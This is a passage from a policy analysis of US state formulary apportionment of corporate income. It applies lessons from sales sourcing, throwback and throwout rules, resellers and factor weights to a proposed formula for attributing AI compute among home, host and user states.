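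In a December 2025 appendix, Jaros found that states with more manufacturing jobs were more likely to adopt a sales-only formula the following year, so these formula changes were not random. If employment in those states was already on a different path, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute part of the difference in employment to the formula.

The evidence that jobs move is therefore weak, which supports the claim that staff are harder to move than bookings. But AI companies have so much compute per employee that moving a job can save them more, relative to wages, than it saves a manufacturer. In the earlier example, moving one job from C to B saved $10,000 a year. For an employee paid $300,000, that is $3.33 per $100 of wages, nearly three times the manufacturer's $1.17. The employment studies also do not test how readily companies would replace employees with contractors.

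## Measuring and defending the sales factor

A company can move a sale to another state more easily than a job or a data centre, because the location of a sale depends on a definition. The seller, the buyer, the office that pays and the person who uses the product may all be in different states. In the running example, the sales factor is the only one in which C, the user state, has the largest share, so C has the most to lose from a bad definition.

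### From the seller's state to the customer's

The general rule for goods, as Kilpatrick summarises it, assigns a sale to the state of the ultimate recipient, regardless of where the goods were shipped from. If a factory in A ships a server to a buyer in C, the sale counts in C. Counting it in A would credit A twice for the same activity, since the factory and its workers are already in A's property and payroll factors.

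A service has no shipping destination, so UDITPA originally assigned the sale to the state where the seller performed the service. If the seller worked in several states, the whole sale went to the one with the largest share of the costs. Many states have since replaced this cost-of-performance rule with market-based sourcing, which uses the customer's location. Under California's *Revenue and Taxation Code section 25136*, sales of services have counted in California since 2013 to the extent that the purchaser receives the benefit there.

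It is often unclear where a business receives a benefit. California's first regulations made companies identify whether each customer was an individual or a business, which proved difficult in practice, as the tax scholar Walter Hellerstein explains in *The Old and the New* (Muse, 2026). The revised regulation, in force for tax years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, drops that distinction. It presumes that the benefit is in California to the extent that the service mainly relates to land or objects there, to intangible property used there, or to people who are physically there when they receive the service. Grant Thornton's *California finalizes amendments to regulation Section 25136-2* (2025) gives the order in which companies must look for evidence:

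1. The company's contracts, or the books and records it normally keeps.
2. Any other source of information.
3. A reasonable approximation.
4. The customer's billing address.

Suppose the AI company sells an assistant to a retailer for $12 million a year. The retailer has its head office in A, and 10,000 of its staff use the assistant: 2,000 in A, 1,000 in B and 7,000 in C. The AI company spends $8 million a year providing the service: $4.4 million on data centres in B, the host state, and $3.6 million on engineers in A, the home state.

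| Rule | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of performance, whole sale to one state | $0 | $12.0m | $0 |
| Cost of performance, divided by cost | $5.4m | $6.6m | $0 |
| Benefit received, by number of users | $2.4m | $1.2m | $8.4m |
| Billing address | $12.0m | $0 | $0 |

Under the original rule, the company could move the entire $12 million from B to A by shifting $0.5 million of its costs. Under California's rule, it would have to change where the retailer's staff work, or at least what its records show about where they work.

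By contrast, the IRS's *Source of Income From Cloud Transactions* (2025) proposed that income from a cloud service should arise where the provider performs the service, regardless of where its customers are. The proposal would separate American from foreign income for federal tax and not affect how states divide income among themselves. It adds up a provider's spending on research and other intangibles, on certain staff and on equipment, and treats the American share of that total as the American share of the income. The IRS relies on a 1941 case about a radio station in Mexico, whose income was foreign although most of its listeners were in the United States and nearly all its advertising revenue came from there.

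This may suit a rule about where work is done, but it would be useless as a third factor in a formula for compute, because a sales factor adds something to the other two only if it measures where customers are. If the sales factor followed the company's chips and payroll equally, it would be 65% in A, 22.5% in B and 12.5% in C, and the equal-weight shares would be the same. C's attributed compute would fall from 266,667 H100-equivalents to 125,000.

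### Sales that no state counts

Assigning a sale to its destination can leave the profit untaxed by either state when the destination state cannot tax the seller. Public Law 86-272, a federal law from 1959, creates many such cases. It bars a state from taxing the income of an out-of-state company whose only business there is soliciting orders for goods, if the company approves and fills the orders from outside the state. The state of origin might not tax the profit either, because its own formula counts the sale at the destination. Tax lawyers call this untaxed profit "nowhere income".

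In an example Jaros cites from South Carolina's revenue department, the state cannot tax an Ohio company with no physical presence there just because South Carolinians can visit its website. In 2021 the Multistate Tax Commission published a narrower reading of the law, under which a business that deals with customers through a website or app is generally active in the customers' state. Some states have adopted that reading, but it does not have the force of law. Law360's *Florida, Plaintiff v. California and Franchise Tax Board of California* mentions cases in New York and New Jersey over how a federal law, evidently this one, applies to internet transactions.

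The 1959 law protects only sellers of goods, so a cloud company could not rely on it. But a formula for compute would have a similar gap wherever a company had customers in a state outside the agreement. Tax law has three ways to fill this gap, including throwback and throwout rules. A throwback rule assigns the sale to the state of origin. A throwout rule removes it from total sales, which raises every other state's share. According to Jaros's table, twenty states have throwback rules and only Maine has a throwout rule. Nearly half the states have repealed one or the other over the past few decades.

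The European Commission's 2011 proposal for a common corporate tax base takes a third approach. It divides a sale among all of a group's companies, in proportion to their labour and assets, if the group has no company in the member state where the customer receives the goods or if the customer is outside the European Union.

Suppose a manufacturer ships everything from A. It makes 40% of its sales to customers in A, 35% to customers in C and 25% to customers in a fourth state, D, where it only solicits orders. It has 80% of its staff and assets in A and 20% in C. If A and C follow the same rule, their sales factors are as follows.

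| Rule | A | C | No state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Throwback | 65.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| Throwout | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0% |
| EU spread | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% |

With a profit of $10 million and a formula based on sales alone, $2.5 million would go untaxed without any of these rules. If A were the only state with a throwout rule, the shares would add up to 88.3%, and about $1.2 million would still go untaxed.

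Suppose that 15 of the 55 points of the AI company's use in C are really in D, and D has not joined the agreement. Under equal weights, 50,000 H100-equivalents become unattributed compute. Throwback would assign them to the state of origin, but for a cloud service that could be either the state whose chips did the work or the state whose company made the sale. If the rule used the chips' location, the company could send D's requests to whichever member state charged least. The EU spread looks like the best of the three for compute, because it needs no origin and the company could change the division only by moving chips or staff. It would give 32,500 of the 50,000 to A, 11,250 to B and 6,250 to C.

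An agreement would also have to define the gap more strictly than American tax law does. According to Kilpatrick, a company generally counts as taxable in another state that has the power to tax it, even if that state chooses not to. If the agreement copied that test and a non-member could measure compute but never did, its customers' share would be left out of every state's total. The better test is whether a member actually counts the use.

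### Revenue, computation or tokens

Companies already record their revenue, and auditors check it. But revenue depends on prices, and people who use a free service generate no subscription revenue. This is partly why the European Parliament wanted a digital presence factor in the tax formula. A compute formula could count the computation that each state's customers use, in H100-equivalent hours, or the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) served to them.

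Suppose the customer-use figures in the example measure computation. Customers in A pay twice as much per unit of computation as customers elsewhere, and customers in C mostly use a small model that produces three times as many tokens per unit.

| Measure | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) | H100-equivalents attributed to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.1% | 3.6% | 39.3% | 214,286 |
| Computation used | 40.0% | 5.0% | 55.0% | 266,667 |
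| Tokens served | 19.0% | 2.4% | 78.6% | 345,238 |

A price cut in C would lower C's share under the first measure even if its residents used the service as before. Under the third measure, C's share is high because its residents use a cheaper model. Measuring computation avoids both problems and is closest to what the agreement divides.

It is also the hardest of the three to fake. As before, A charges $100 a year per H100-equivalent and C charges $300. Suppose the company gives away use in B, which charges nothing for attributed compute, to dilute the shares of A and C. Raising B's factor from 5% to 15% would require about 12% more total customer use and would save the company about $7.2 million a year. If half of its chips serve customers, the extra work would keep about 59,000 H100-equivalents busy all year, and the electricity alone would cost about $36 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour.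 If the formula counted tokens instead, the company could generate them with a tiny model for a small fraction of that.

Measuring computation by customer is difficult because one chip may process many customers' requests at once. A company could instead record the chip-hours each model uses and divide them among states by the number of tokens the model serves in each. The computation needed per token varies much less within one model than between models, though it is still higher for a long document than for a short question. The company would need records of use by state, but nobody would have to see what customers asked.

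### Training runs without a customer

AI companies also use their chips to train their own models. If half of the example company's computation is internal training, the formula must either exclude that half from the sales factor or assign it to a state.

This choice does not arise directly under a profit formula, because research produces no receipts until the company sells something. If the compute formula likewise counts only customers' use, the factor stays at 40% for A, 5% for B and 55% for C, and the agreement in effect divides the training among the states according to where customers use existing products. Assigning the training to A, where the researchers work, would raise A's factor to 70% and lower C's to 27.5%, reducing C's attributed compute from 266,667 H100-equivalents to 175,000. If all the training ran on chips in B and was counted there, B's total would nearly double, from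 166,667 to 325,000.

The IRS had a similar problem with software, because a cloud provider's research this year may support products it sells years later, and tracing each expense to a future sale would be impractical. Its proposal therefore uses current research spending on the same line of products as a proxy for the software customers use now. It assigns that spending to the places where the provider's research staff work, which for most AI training would be the home state.

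Leaving internal training out seems right if the agreement divides benefits or costs. The chip and payroll factors already reflect where the training happens, and today's customers are a fair guess at who will use the next model. If the agreement assigns responsibility for dangerous training, the home state is the better choice, because C's government should not answer for a run that its residents did not request and may never benefit from.

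Leaving training out of the sales factor can give customers too much weight when a company has few of them. If a laboratory uses 99% of its computation for training and serves one pilot customer, in C, its sales factor would be 100% in C, and the formula would attribute a third of its compute to C. Reducing the factor's weight when customers use only a small part of the total would prevent this. Officials would also have to check which computation companies label internal. If a customer orders a model and pays for the training, the run is work for that customer, even if the contract calls the payment a licence fee for the finished model.

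### Billing address, contracting company and final user

Suppose a hospital group pays its bills from an office in state A, buys through a purchasing company in B and has all its doctors in C. If the doctors use the AI company's assistant, the billing address puts the sale in A, the contract puts it in B and the final users put it in C.

The billing address is the easiest location to check, but it is also the easiest to change. California uses it only as a last resort for most services but requires it for some professional services. According to Grant Thornton, a business with more than 250 customers for one type of professional service must use the customers' billing addresses, unless a single customer provides more than 5% of the receipts. With many customers, errors in opposite directions may partly cancel out, but not if the seller offers a discount for paying from an office in B. Technology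 consulting counts as a professional service, so a company might also describe a subscription as consulting to qualify for the billing-address method.

Sourcing income to the place where a contract is signed is no better. One commenter asked the IRS to let providers do this, but the IRS declined because that place may have nothing to do with the service. However, the IRS proposed to consider each company in a group separately, so the choice of contracting company still matters. A critic warned that American affiliates could do most of the development while a foreign affiliate signed the contracts and reported the income as foreign, and called such structures "commonly-used". In a 1997 case, a foreign company's income from research services was foreign even though it had subcontracted the research to affiliates and outsiders, including its own American subsidiary. The IRS kept the company-by-company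 approach, which it considered easier to administer, but said it might revise it.

If a compute formula uses combined reporting and its sales factor assigns sales to the state where users are, having an affiliate in B sign the contracts with customers in C does not change the compute attributed to each state.

The term "final user" also needs a definition. If patients in a fourth state talk to the hospital's automated assistant, either they or the hospital could be the user. State courts face similar questions about services that pass through an intermediary, and Hellerstein's highlights of 2025 include a Minnesota Supreme Court decision on pharmacy benefits management. One workable rule for compute would treat the person whose request starts the computation as the user. For software that sends requests on its own, the user could be the business that runs it.

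### Resellers

Combined reporting does not cover an unrelated reseller. Suppose users in C buy services accounting for 30 percentage points of the AI company's sales through a reseller in B. If the formula assigns sales to the first buyer's state, C's sales factor falls from 55% to 25% and B's rises from 5% to 35%. Under equal weights, 100,000 H100-equivalents move from C to B, and the AI company saves $30 million a year, which it could share with the reseller. The compute attributed to C would also drop from 266,667 to 166,667 H100-equivalents, below the cap of 200,000 used in earlier examples, although its residents use as much computation as before. With all the weight on sales, the shift would be 300,000.

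A look-through rule counts the use where the reseller's customers are. California's revised regulation applies such a rule to asset managers, who invest other people's money for a fee. A manager's direct client may be a fund that only pools investors' money and passes it to another fund. The manager must look past such funds to the investors who independently decided to invest, and divide its fees among states according to the value that investors in each state hold. If the manager doesn't have those figures, it may use a reasonable estimate.

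A compute reseller resembles a pooling fund because it passes on capacity that others decide to use. But it may refuse to give its customer list to a supplier that competes with it. The agreement could have resellers report totals by state directly to the inspectors, and it would need a default for those that don't. The table compares possible defaults, using the same charges as before.

| Where the reseller's 30 points count | C's factor | H100-equivalents attributed to C | Company's yearly saving |
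|---|---|---|---|
| Final users, in C | 55.0% | 266,667 | none |
| Reseller's address, in B | 25.0% | 166,667 | $30.0m |
| Thrown back to the home state, A | 25.0% | 166,667 | $20.0m |
| Spread by chips and payroll | 28.8% | 179,167 | $19.8m |
| Thrown out of the total | 35.7% | 202,381 | $13.6m |

Throwback is a weak defence here. An ordinary throwback rule would not apply, because B is a member and counts the use. If the agreement extended the rule to unreported resales, every H100-equivalent would again be assigned to a state, but C would recover nothing and the company would still save $20 million. Throwout does better only because C is a large market for the company's other sales. The EU spread, the best rule for customers in non-member states, returns little to C because C has few of the chips and staff.

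Only look-through removes the whole gain, so the default for unreported resales should make reporting the better option. The agreement could assign these resales to the state with the highest charge among those where the reseller does business, in this case C. Under a cap, it could assign them to the state closest to its limit, although this might penalize a state that had no part in withholding the information.

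Copying California's order of evidence would be risky for the same reason. If a company had no records of its users, its sales would be assigned to the billing address, which here is the reseller's office in B. The step before that lets a company use its own approximation unless the tax agency shows that it is unreasonable. An agreement on compute could instead require the company to show that its approximation is reasonable, since the company designs the records.

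Technical evidence of location can also be unreliable, because a multinational customer may send all its staff's requests through one office's network, and individuals can disguise their location with a virtual private network. Inspectors could check this evidence against payment records and the customer's own staff numbers. Small errors matter less than mistakes about large resale contracts, and inspectors could identify those contracts from the company's list of biggest buyers.

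Tax experience suggests that companies do arrange sales with the formula in mind, but it does not show on what scale. *Alternative Apportionment* (Hamilton 2026) quotes a speaker at a tax administrators' conference who said that revenue agencies commonly use their relief clauses against inflated sales factors and tax-motivated structures. Taxable income is estimated to have fallen in the long run after states moved to sales alone, which Jaros interprets as consistent with companies creating more nowhere income. But that estimate is imprecise, and the analysis does not directly control for throwback rules. Clausing's finding that recorded sales barely responded to state tax policy also counts against a large effect. However, a cloud contract is probably easier to reroute than a shipment of goods, and the reward in the example would cover large legal fees.

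### Bundles and one-off receipts

Many companies sell AI as part of a larger package, such as office software or a support contract. California requires a company to assign the revenue from each part to a state separately, based on that part's value. If the separate values are not readily available, the main purpose of the contract determines where all the revenue goes. Suppose a $100 million contract combines an AI service for users in C with technical support for an office in B. If the seller values the AI service at $40 million instead of $60 million, it moves $20 million of revenue from C to B. If it gives no separate values and can argue that support is the main purpose, it may assign the whole $100 million to B. Measuring computation avoids this problem, because the AI service uses the same chips however the seller splits the price.

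A large one-off receipt can distort the sales factor even when nobody intends it to. If a company sells a factory, the price may exceed its ordinary sales for the year. California excludes such a sale from the factor if it is outside the company's normal business, infrequent, and large enough that removing it cuts total sales by at least 5%. The profit from the sale stays in the tax base.

Florida challenged this rule in October 2025 in its *Motion for Leave to File a Bill of Complaint* (2025), which gives the example of a company based entirely in Florida. The company earns $900,000 from a one-time sale of its factories there and $100,000 from selling widgets, half of them in California. California accounts for 5% of its total sales, but the rule excludes the factory sale, which raises that share to 50%, so California taxes $500,000 of the company's income. Florida's own formula assigns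 97.5% of the income to Florida, so the two states together tax 147.5% of it. If the factories were in California instead, the rule would still assign California only 50% of the income, although 95% of the sales would be there. Florida argued that the rule rewards companies for staying in California.

The State of California's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) defended the rule, which dates from 1973, as a way to keep one unusual transaction from outweighing a company's everyday business. An asset may gain value over many years, partly through sales in many states, and counting its sale in full would give nearly all the gain to one state. California also pointed out that Florida lets its own officials adjust the factor when an occasional sale would materially distort it. The defence is stronger for a brand or customer goodwill, which sales help to build, than for the factories in Florida's example.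 The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Florida, Plaintiff v. California and Franchise Tax Board of California* (2025), records that on 1 June 2026 the justices, with Thomas and Alito dissenting, refused to let Florida file its complaint, so they did not decide between the two states.

Timing can cause the same problem. Hamilton describes a case between Apple and Nebraska in which foreign profits earned over more than a decade appeared on a single return for 2017. Both sides proposed adjusting the sales factor, and the court sent the case back for a new determination.

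When the formula divides compute, a one-off receipt adds nothing to the total, but it can still change the states' shares if the factor measures revenue. Suppose the AI company's ordinary revenue is split among the states in the same proportions as customer use, and it sells a subsidiary to a buyer in B for half a year's ordinary revenue. C's factor falls from 55% to 36.7%, and the formula attributes about 61,000 fewer H100-equivalents to C. If the factor measures computation instead, the sale has no effect because it uses no chips, and a customer in B that pays for five years in advance changes the shares only when it uses the service.

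A one-off job that does use chips should count in the sales factor. Suppose a government in B orders a single training run that takes half as much computation as all other customers use in a year. California's special rule covers only sales of property, such as factories and patents, and an agreement should not extend it to this training run, because the chips were actually used for B. If B's total jumps for one year as a result, averaging the factor over several years would smooth the jump while still counting the use.

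## Choosing weights, and why US states moved to sales alone

After defining its factors, an agreement has to decide how much weight to give each one. In the running example, the choice of weights can change the compute attributed to C, the user state, more than fivefold. Most US states started with equal weights for property, payroll and sales, and nearly all have since given sales more weight. They did so mainly to attract factories and jobs, and a state negotiating over compute might have different motives.

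### From Iowa to Kansas

Iowa was the first state to move to sales alone. It had divided corporate income by formula since 1934. For some years companies could choose between the three factors and sales alone, but then the state's tax commission made sales alone compulsory. Moorman Manufacturing, which made animal feed in Illinois and sold some of it in Iowa, objected. According to Jaros, the company used three factors until 1960, complied with the sales-only rule from 1961 to 1964, and went back to three factors in 1965 without the commission's consent.

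Suppose a company has all its property and payroll in Illinois and makes 20% of its sales in Iowa and the rest in Illinois. If both states weight property, payroll and sales equally, Iowa taxes 6.7% of the company's income and Illinois taxes 93.3%. If Iowa switches to sales alone and Illinois doesn't, Iowa taxes 20% and Illinois still taxes 93.3%, so together they tax 113.3% of its income. Moorman argued that Iowa was taxing income from outside its borders.

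In *Moorman Mfg. Co. v. Bair* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Iowa's sales-only formula by six votes to three. The Due Process Clause requires a minimal connection between a company's activities and the state, and a rational relationship between the income attributed to the state and what the company does there. The court accepted that Iowa's formula would sometimes attribute too much or too little income to the state, but said the same of Illinois's three-factor formula.

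Moorman also relied on the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states may burden trade with one another. The court found no proof of where Moorman's profits arose, so any double taxation was speculative. Even if the two states' claims overlapped, the Illinois formula might have caused the overlap as much as Iowa's. To forbid every overlap, judges would have had to choose one formula for the whole country, and the majority left that to Congress. Brennan dissented in *Moorman Manufacturing Co. v. Bair*, arguing that commercial activity inside the state should determine its share, rather than the volume of sales.

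Congress has not imposed a uniform formula, although the tax lawyer Peter Faber writes in *A State and Local Tax Practitioner's Insights on Formulary Apportionment* that he and many others have urged it to. Florida's suit against California, which the Supreme Court declined to hear, seemed to reopen the question of whether formulas based on sales alone are constitutional. Avi-Yonah (2026), in *Should Single-Sales-Factor Formulas Be Constitutional?*, saw in the suit an implicit claim that they are not, and called the complaint unjustified.

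Since *Moorman*, each state has been free to choose its own weights. Many first doubled the weight on sales, so that sales counts for half and property and payroll for a quarter each. Florida had used this formula since it introduced its corporate income tax in 1971, and Massachusetts adopted it for most companies in 1976. Jaros counts twenty-five states that made the change, mostly in the 1990s and 2000s.

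States moved to sales alone slowly at first. By Jaros's dates, four states used it by the end of 1999 and 13 by the end of 2007, including six that switched that year. The number reached 23 in 2016 and 36 in 2025, when Massachusetts and Montana switched. Kansas also passed a law in 2025 to make the change.

### How many states use each formula

The Federation of Tax Administrators' *State Apportionment of Corporate Income* (2022) lists the formula each state applied to general manufacturing businesses at the start of 2022.

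| Formula | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Sales alone | 30 |
| Sales alone or another formula, depending on the company's choice or the state's rules | 6 |
| Three factors, sales double-weighted | 5 |
| Three factors, sales triple-weighted | 1 |
| Three factors, equal weights | 4 |

The 30 sales-only jurisdictions include the District of Columbia and Texas. The remaining five states have no corporate income tax formula. The table supports any count from 30 to 36, depending on how many of the six mixed cases one classifies as sales-only.

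The Tax Foundation counted 29 states using sales alone for tax year 2020 and 38 in its table for 2026. Of the other states in the 2026 table, Florida and Virginia give sales half the weight, and six weight the factors equally: Alaska, Hawaii, Kansas, New Mexico, North Dakota and Oklahoma. Kansas is presumably among the six because its new law had not yet taken effect.

The Tax Foundation's count of 38 falls to 36 states without the District of Columbia and Texas, which taxes gross receipts. Jaros's list of dates also has 36 states, but not the same ones. Jaros includes North Dakota, where some companies can use sales alone, and leaves out Mississippi, which sets other formulas for some kinds of business and uses sales alone for the rest. The Tax Foundation does the reverse. New Hampshire can count either way because it has two business taxes with different formulas. A published total therefore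 depends on its date, on whether optional formulas count, and on which businesses and taxes it covers.

### Why each state gains by switching

A weight on property or payroll works like a tax on investing or hiring, so a state that removes it becomes a cheaper place to produce relative to neighbours that keep theirs.

Suppose states X and Y both tax profit at 8%. A company earns $100 million and makes half its sales in each. It's deciding which state to concentrate its production in, and will put 60% of its property and payroll there and 40% in the other.

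| Formulas | Total tax if most production is in X | Total tax if most production is in Y | State with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights in both | $8.00m | $8.00m | neither |
| Sales alone in X, equal weights in Y | $7.47m | $8.53m | X |
| Equal weights in X, sales alone in Y | $8.53m | $7.47m | Y |
| Sales alone in both | $8.00m | $8.00m | neither |

Switching to sales alone gives X an advantage of $1.07 million a year if Y keeps equal weights, and removes a disadvantage of the same size if Y has already switched. Y faces the same choice, so each state does better by switching whatever the other does, but once both have switched neither has gained anything over the other. A state that then went back alone would bring back the charge on its own producers.

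The two states may also lose revenue. Suppose a fifth of the company's sales go to a third state that cannot tax the company, the remaining sales are split equally between X and Y, and neither X nor Y has a throwback rule. Under equal weights, X and Y together tax 93.3% of the profit. Under sales alone, they tax 80%, and their combined revenue falls from $7.47 million to $6.4 million.

According to Jaros, Edmiston modelled states' choice of weights in 2002 as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by acting in its own interest but all end up worse off than if they had held back. *An Assessment of Global Formula Apportionment*, a 2019 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by De Mooij, Liu and Prihardini, cites the same study for a more favourable result, long-term economic gains if every state moved to sales. Both results can be true if revenue falls while production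 becomes more efficient.

Jaros calls a state market-intensive if its share of a company's sales is larger than the average of its property and payroll shares, and production-intensive if it is smaller. A market-intensive state collects more tax as soon as it switches to sales alone, while a production-intensive state collects less. In a model by Anand and Sansing, which De Mooij and colleagues review, production-intensive states have a reason to keep weight on production.

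Many switched anyway, including Michigan with its car factories. Jaros argues that once market-intensive states have switched, the others risk losing their factories. Omer and Shelley found that a state was more likely to change its weights if its neighbours had done so, and Deskins and Hill found that states with higher tax rates moved faster. Both results fit this explanation, since the charge on a factory is the property weight multiplied by the tax rate.

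### For and against sales alone

Supporters of using sales alone argue first that it encourages local production. According to the Tax Foundation, legislators like the formula because companies can build plants and hire workers in the state without raising their tax there. It also shifts part of the tax burden to companies that sell in the state but produce elsewhere. The formula is also simple, since nobody has to value property or decide where a travelling employee works.

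The third argument is that customers rarely move because of a company's tax bill, but the company can choose where to put its factories. In theoretical work that De Mooij and colleagues review, countries cut their tax rates most when the formula uses assets, less when it uses payroll, and least when it uses sales. One model of the European Union suggests that a sales-only formula would raise average corporate tax rates by two percentage points.

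The main objection is that the formula leaves out production. A state may educate a company's workers and maintain the roads to its factory, yet tax none of its profit if all the customers live elsewhere. The Tax Foundation acknowledges that property and payroll are more closely related than sales are to the costs a company imposes and the public services it benefits from.

When sales carry all the weight, the definition of a sale also matters more. Two lawyers at the Council On State Taxation, which represents companies, make this point in Muse's *An Ounce of Prevention* (2026). NuStar sold fuel in Texas ports to foreign ships, which burned it outside Texas waters. The Texas Supreme Court held that the sales counted in Texas because the buyers took delivery there. The lawyers also cite Smithfield, a pork producer that has challenged California's sales-only formula because nearly all its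 production is elsewhere.

Business groups both support and oppose apportioning profit by sales alone. A manufacturer gains from the formula in the state where it has its factories and loses in states where it only sells, so it may well support the formula in one state's legislature and fight it in another state's courts. Gandhi, quoted by Hamilton, describes the formula's spread as a business-driven political initiative with its origins in "tax avoidance and tax minimization", and concludes that its wide adoption gives it no special legitimacy. The number of states using the formula is therefore poor evidence that sales are the best measure of where profit arises, although the formula's origins do not make it wrong.

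Massachusetts TERC's *Proposed Massachusetts Tax Expenditures Evaluation Summary*, a state review of tax breaks, shows who had a reason to lobby. In 2017 the state double-weighted sales for most companies and used sales alone for manufacturers and for firms that serve mutual funds. Compared with equal weights, these formulas saved 7,049 companies $552 million and cost about 9,600 others $159 million. Manufacturers that qualified for sales alone received 87% of the net saving. Companies with at least 500 employees were a tenth of those affected and received 69% of the net saving.

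### What happened to state revenue

The Massachusetts review estimated the cost to the state at $398 million for fiscal year 2018, rising to $439 million for 2022. To estimate who gained, it applied both formulas to the same tax returns, which assumes that no company moved or expanded because of the formula. Studies that compare states over time can capture such responses, but they have to separate the formula's effect from other changes.

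Jaros had no access to company returns, so the paper estimates each state's taxable corporate income by dividing its tax collections by its tax rate. The main comparison is between six states that switched in 2007 and nine that switched between 2015 and 2018, using data from 1990 to 2014. It produced the 29% fall mentioned earlier, an imprecise estimate with a 95% range from a fall of about 56% to a rise of about 15%.

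The year-by-year estimates make the 29% look even less reliable. That figure compares the average for 2007 to 2014 with the average for all earlier years, but taxable income in the six states had been falling relative to the other nine since about 1999. Measured against 2006, the last year before the switch, the average fall is about 6%, so roughly four fifths of the decline happened before the formula changed.

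In a second test, Jaros compared each of 26 states with a weighted mix of states that had not yet switched, chosen to match its past revenue. Taxable income was on average about 4% lower in the first three years and 9% lower in the longer run. Long-run estimates for individual states range from 71% lower in Michigan to about 100% higher in Connecticut. Only the estimates for Michigan, Indiana and Delaware are statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three are negative. Jaros attributes Michigan's result mainly to the volatile car industry.

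Jaros found no general effect on other taxes, which might have risen if the formula had brought in much new business. An earlier study of all states from 2001 to 2008, by Dubin and Landers (2009), found that a higher sales weight was generally, but not always, associated with a smaller corporate tax base.

Clausing found that state tax policy affected revenue but had little effect on economic activity. If both findings are right, a state that cuts its production weights loses tax revenue and gains little investment. Gupta and Hofmann, according to De Mooij and colleagues, did find that manufacturing investment fell as the tax burden on property rose, but their data end in 1996. The employment studies discussed earlier are no more conclusive.

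The evidence for a revenue loss is therefore suggestive, and it comes mostly from averages that hide large differences between states. It does not support the hope that switching to sales alone pays for itself. A state could still have good reason to switch if its neighbours already had, because it might otherwise lose factories to them. None of these studies directly measures how many factories a state would have lost by not switching.

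### How the choice would redistribute profit among countries

Between countries, the choice of factor could move far more money than it does between US states. De Mooij and colleagues estimated what would happen if countries divided multinationals' profits by formula. One of their datasets covers American multinationals from 2011 to 2016. They grouped ten countries separately as "investment hubs", including Ireland, Luxembourg and Singapore, because their foreign investment is very high relative to the size of their economies.

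| Share of American multinationals' | United States | Investment hubs | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Fixed assets | 80% | about 3% | 17% |
| Number of employees | 66% | about 2% | 32% |

The hubs report 10% of the profit but have only 2–3% of the assets or employees, so they would lose revenue whether the formula used assets or employees. Under some formulas, their tax revenue from these companies would fall by more than 70%. US revenue would rise by 20% if the formula used assets and by 1% if it used employees. The median country in the rest of the world would lose about 20% with assets but gain with employees.

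Developing countries' revenue depends heavily on whether the formula counts employees or payroll. In the median country outside the OECD, revenue would rise by nearly 85% if the formula counted employees but fall if it counted payroll, because wages there are low. Revenue would also rise under a formula based on where customers are, and De Mooij and colleagues suggest this is because these countries consume a lot relative to what they produce.

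These simulations hold companies' behaviour fixed. In an earlier simulation cited by De Mooij and colleagues, the United States gained a lot by adopting an equal-weight formula on its own, but the gain almost disappeared once companies could respond by outsourcing in high-tax countries and merging in low-tax ones. De Mooij and colleagues expect companies to respond less to a formula based on customers, but warn that resellers could turn low-tax countries into sales hubs.

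The choice of weights has come up again in tax negotiations at the United Nations. In *Revisiting Formulary Apportionment in the UN Tax Negotiations*, Delpeuch, Laffitte and colleagues (2026) expect countries with large consumer markets to favour sales and exporters to favour payroll or assets. They estimate that apportionment by formula would move about 30% of the world's taxing rights over large multinationals between countries. The biggest winners would gain nearly 4% of the world total, and the biggest losers would lose about as much.

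Part of the 30% is double taxation, not a transfer from one country to another. Delpeuch and colleagues let each country pick equal weights or sales alone, whichever gave it more, and then added up the gains. Because the countries chose differently, their claims added up to more than the total profit, as Iowa's and Illinois's did.

### Weights for compute

The table applies five sets of weights to the company in the running example. The last column uses the earlier annual charges per attributed H100-equivalent, which are $100 in A (the home state), nothing in B (the host state) and $300 in C.

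| Weights | A (home) | B (host) | C (user) | Company's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 50% | 40% | 10% | $80.0m |
| Chips and payroll, half each | 65% | 22.5% | 12.5% | $102.5m |
| Equal weights | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% | $136.7m |
| Double-weighted use | 52.5% | 13.75% | 33.75% | $153.8m |
| Use alone | 40% | 5% | 55% | $205.0m |

If the purpose is to limit hardware, chips should have all the weight, for the reasons given earlier. If countries are to pay into a fund according to how much they benefit from AI, use should have the most weight, but not all of it, because the home and host states benefit too. Double-weighting use, which gives it half the total, allows for this, but an agreement could equally well give it 40% or 60%, since there is no theoretical reason to choose exactly half.

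An agreement about responsibility for dangerous training should give little or no weight to use, since customers do not decide what the company trains. Giving chips and payroll half the weight each would attribute most of the compute to the state where the company directs its training and much of the rest to the state that could cut the power.

In Jaros's terms, A and B are production-intensive and C is market-intensive. If states receive tax revenue or payments from a fund based on the compute attributed to them, A and B get more from the formula based on chips and payroll than from any formula that includes use. A majority would therefore prefer the chips and payroll formula to each of the other four in the table, and C would resist it.

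The company would prefer a formula that counts only chips. Most of its users are in C, where the charge is high, but only a tenth of its chips are there, so this formula gives it the lowest bill. American manufacturers likewise wanted the weight on whatever they had least of in the states that taxed them, so they lobbied for the opposite formula, one without property. Governments should expect AI companies to present their preferred weights as the natural measure of compute.

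The weights also determine how much the company saves each year by moving one chip, one job or one percentage point of its recorded customer use from C to B, as the next table shows.

| Weights | One chip | One job | One point of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | $300 | $0 | $0 |
| Equal weights | $100 | $10,000 | $1.0m |
| Double-weighted use | $75 | $7,500 | $1.5m |
| Use alone | $0 | $0 | $3.0m |

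The best argument for a formula based on use alone is that it removes the company's tax reason to put chips or staff in one state instead of another. But the company would save three times as much as under equal weights by changing where it records its customers. If it could route the reseller contract from the previous section through B unnoticed, it would save $90 million a year instead of $30 million.

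Real users in C are unlikely to move to B for the company's benefit, so the claim that customers move less is probably as true of AI as of other products. But this helps only if inspectors can find out where the users are. If they can't, giving chips some weight means that an error in the use figures affects only part of the total. The US experience is a limited guide, because the states that moved to sales alone could rely on decades of tax audits and court rulings about where a sale takes place.

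### Would a cap remove the chip factor?

US states dropped property from their formulas so that companies would build there. A host state under a compute cap would want to drop the chip factor too, because each chip on its territory would then use up less of its allowance.

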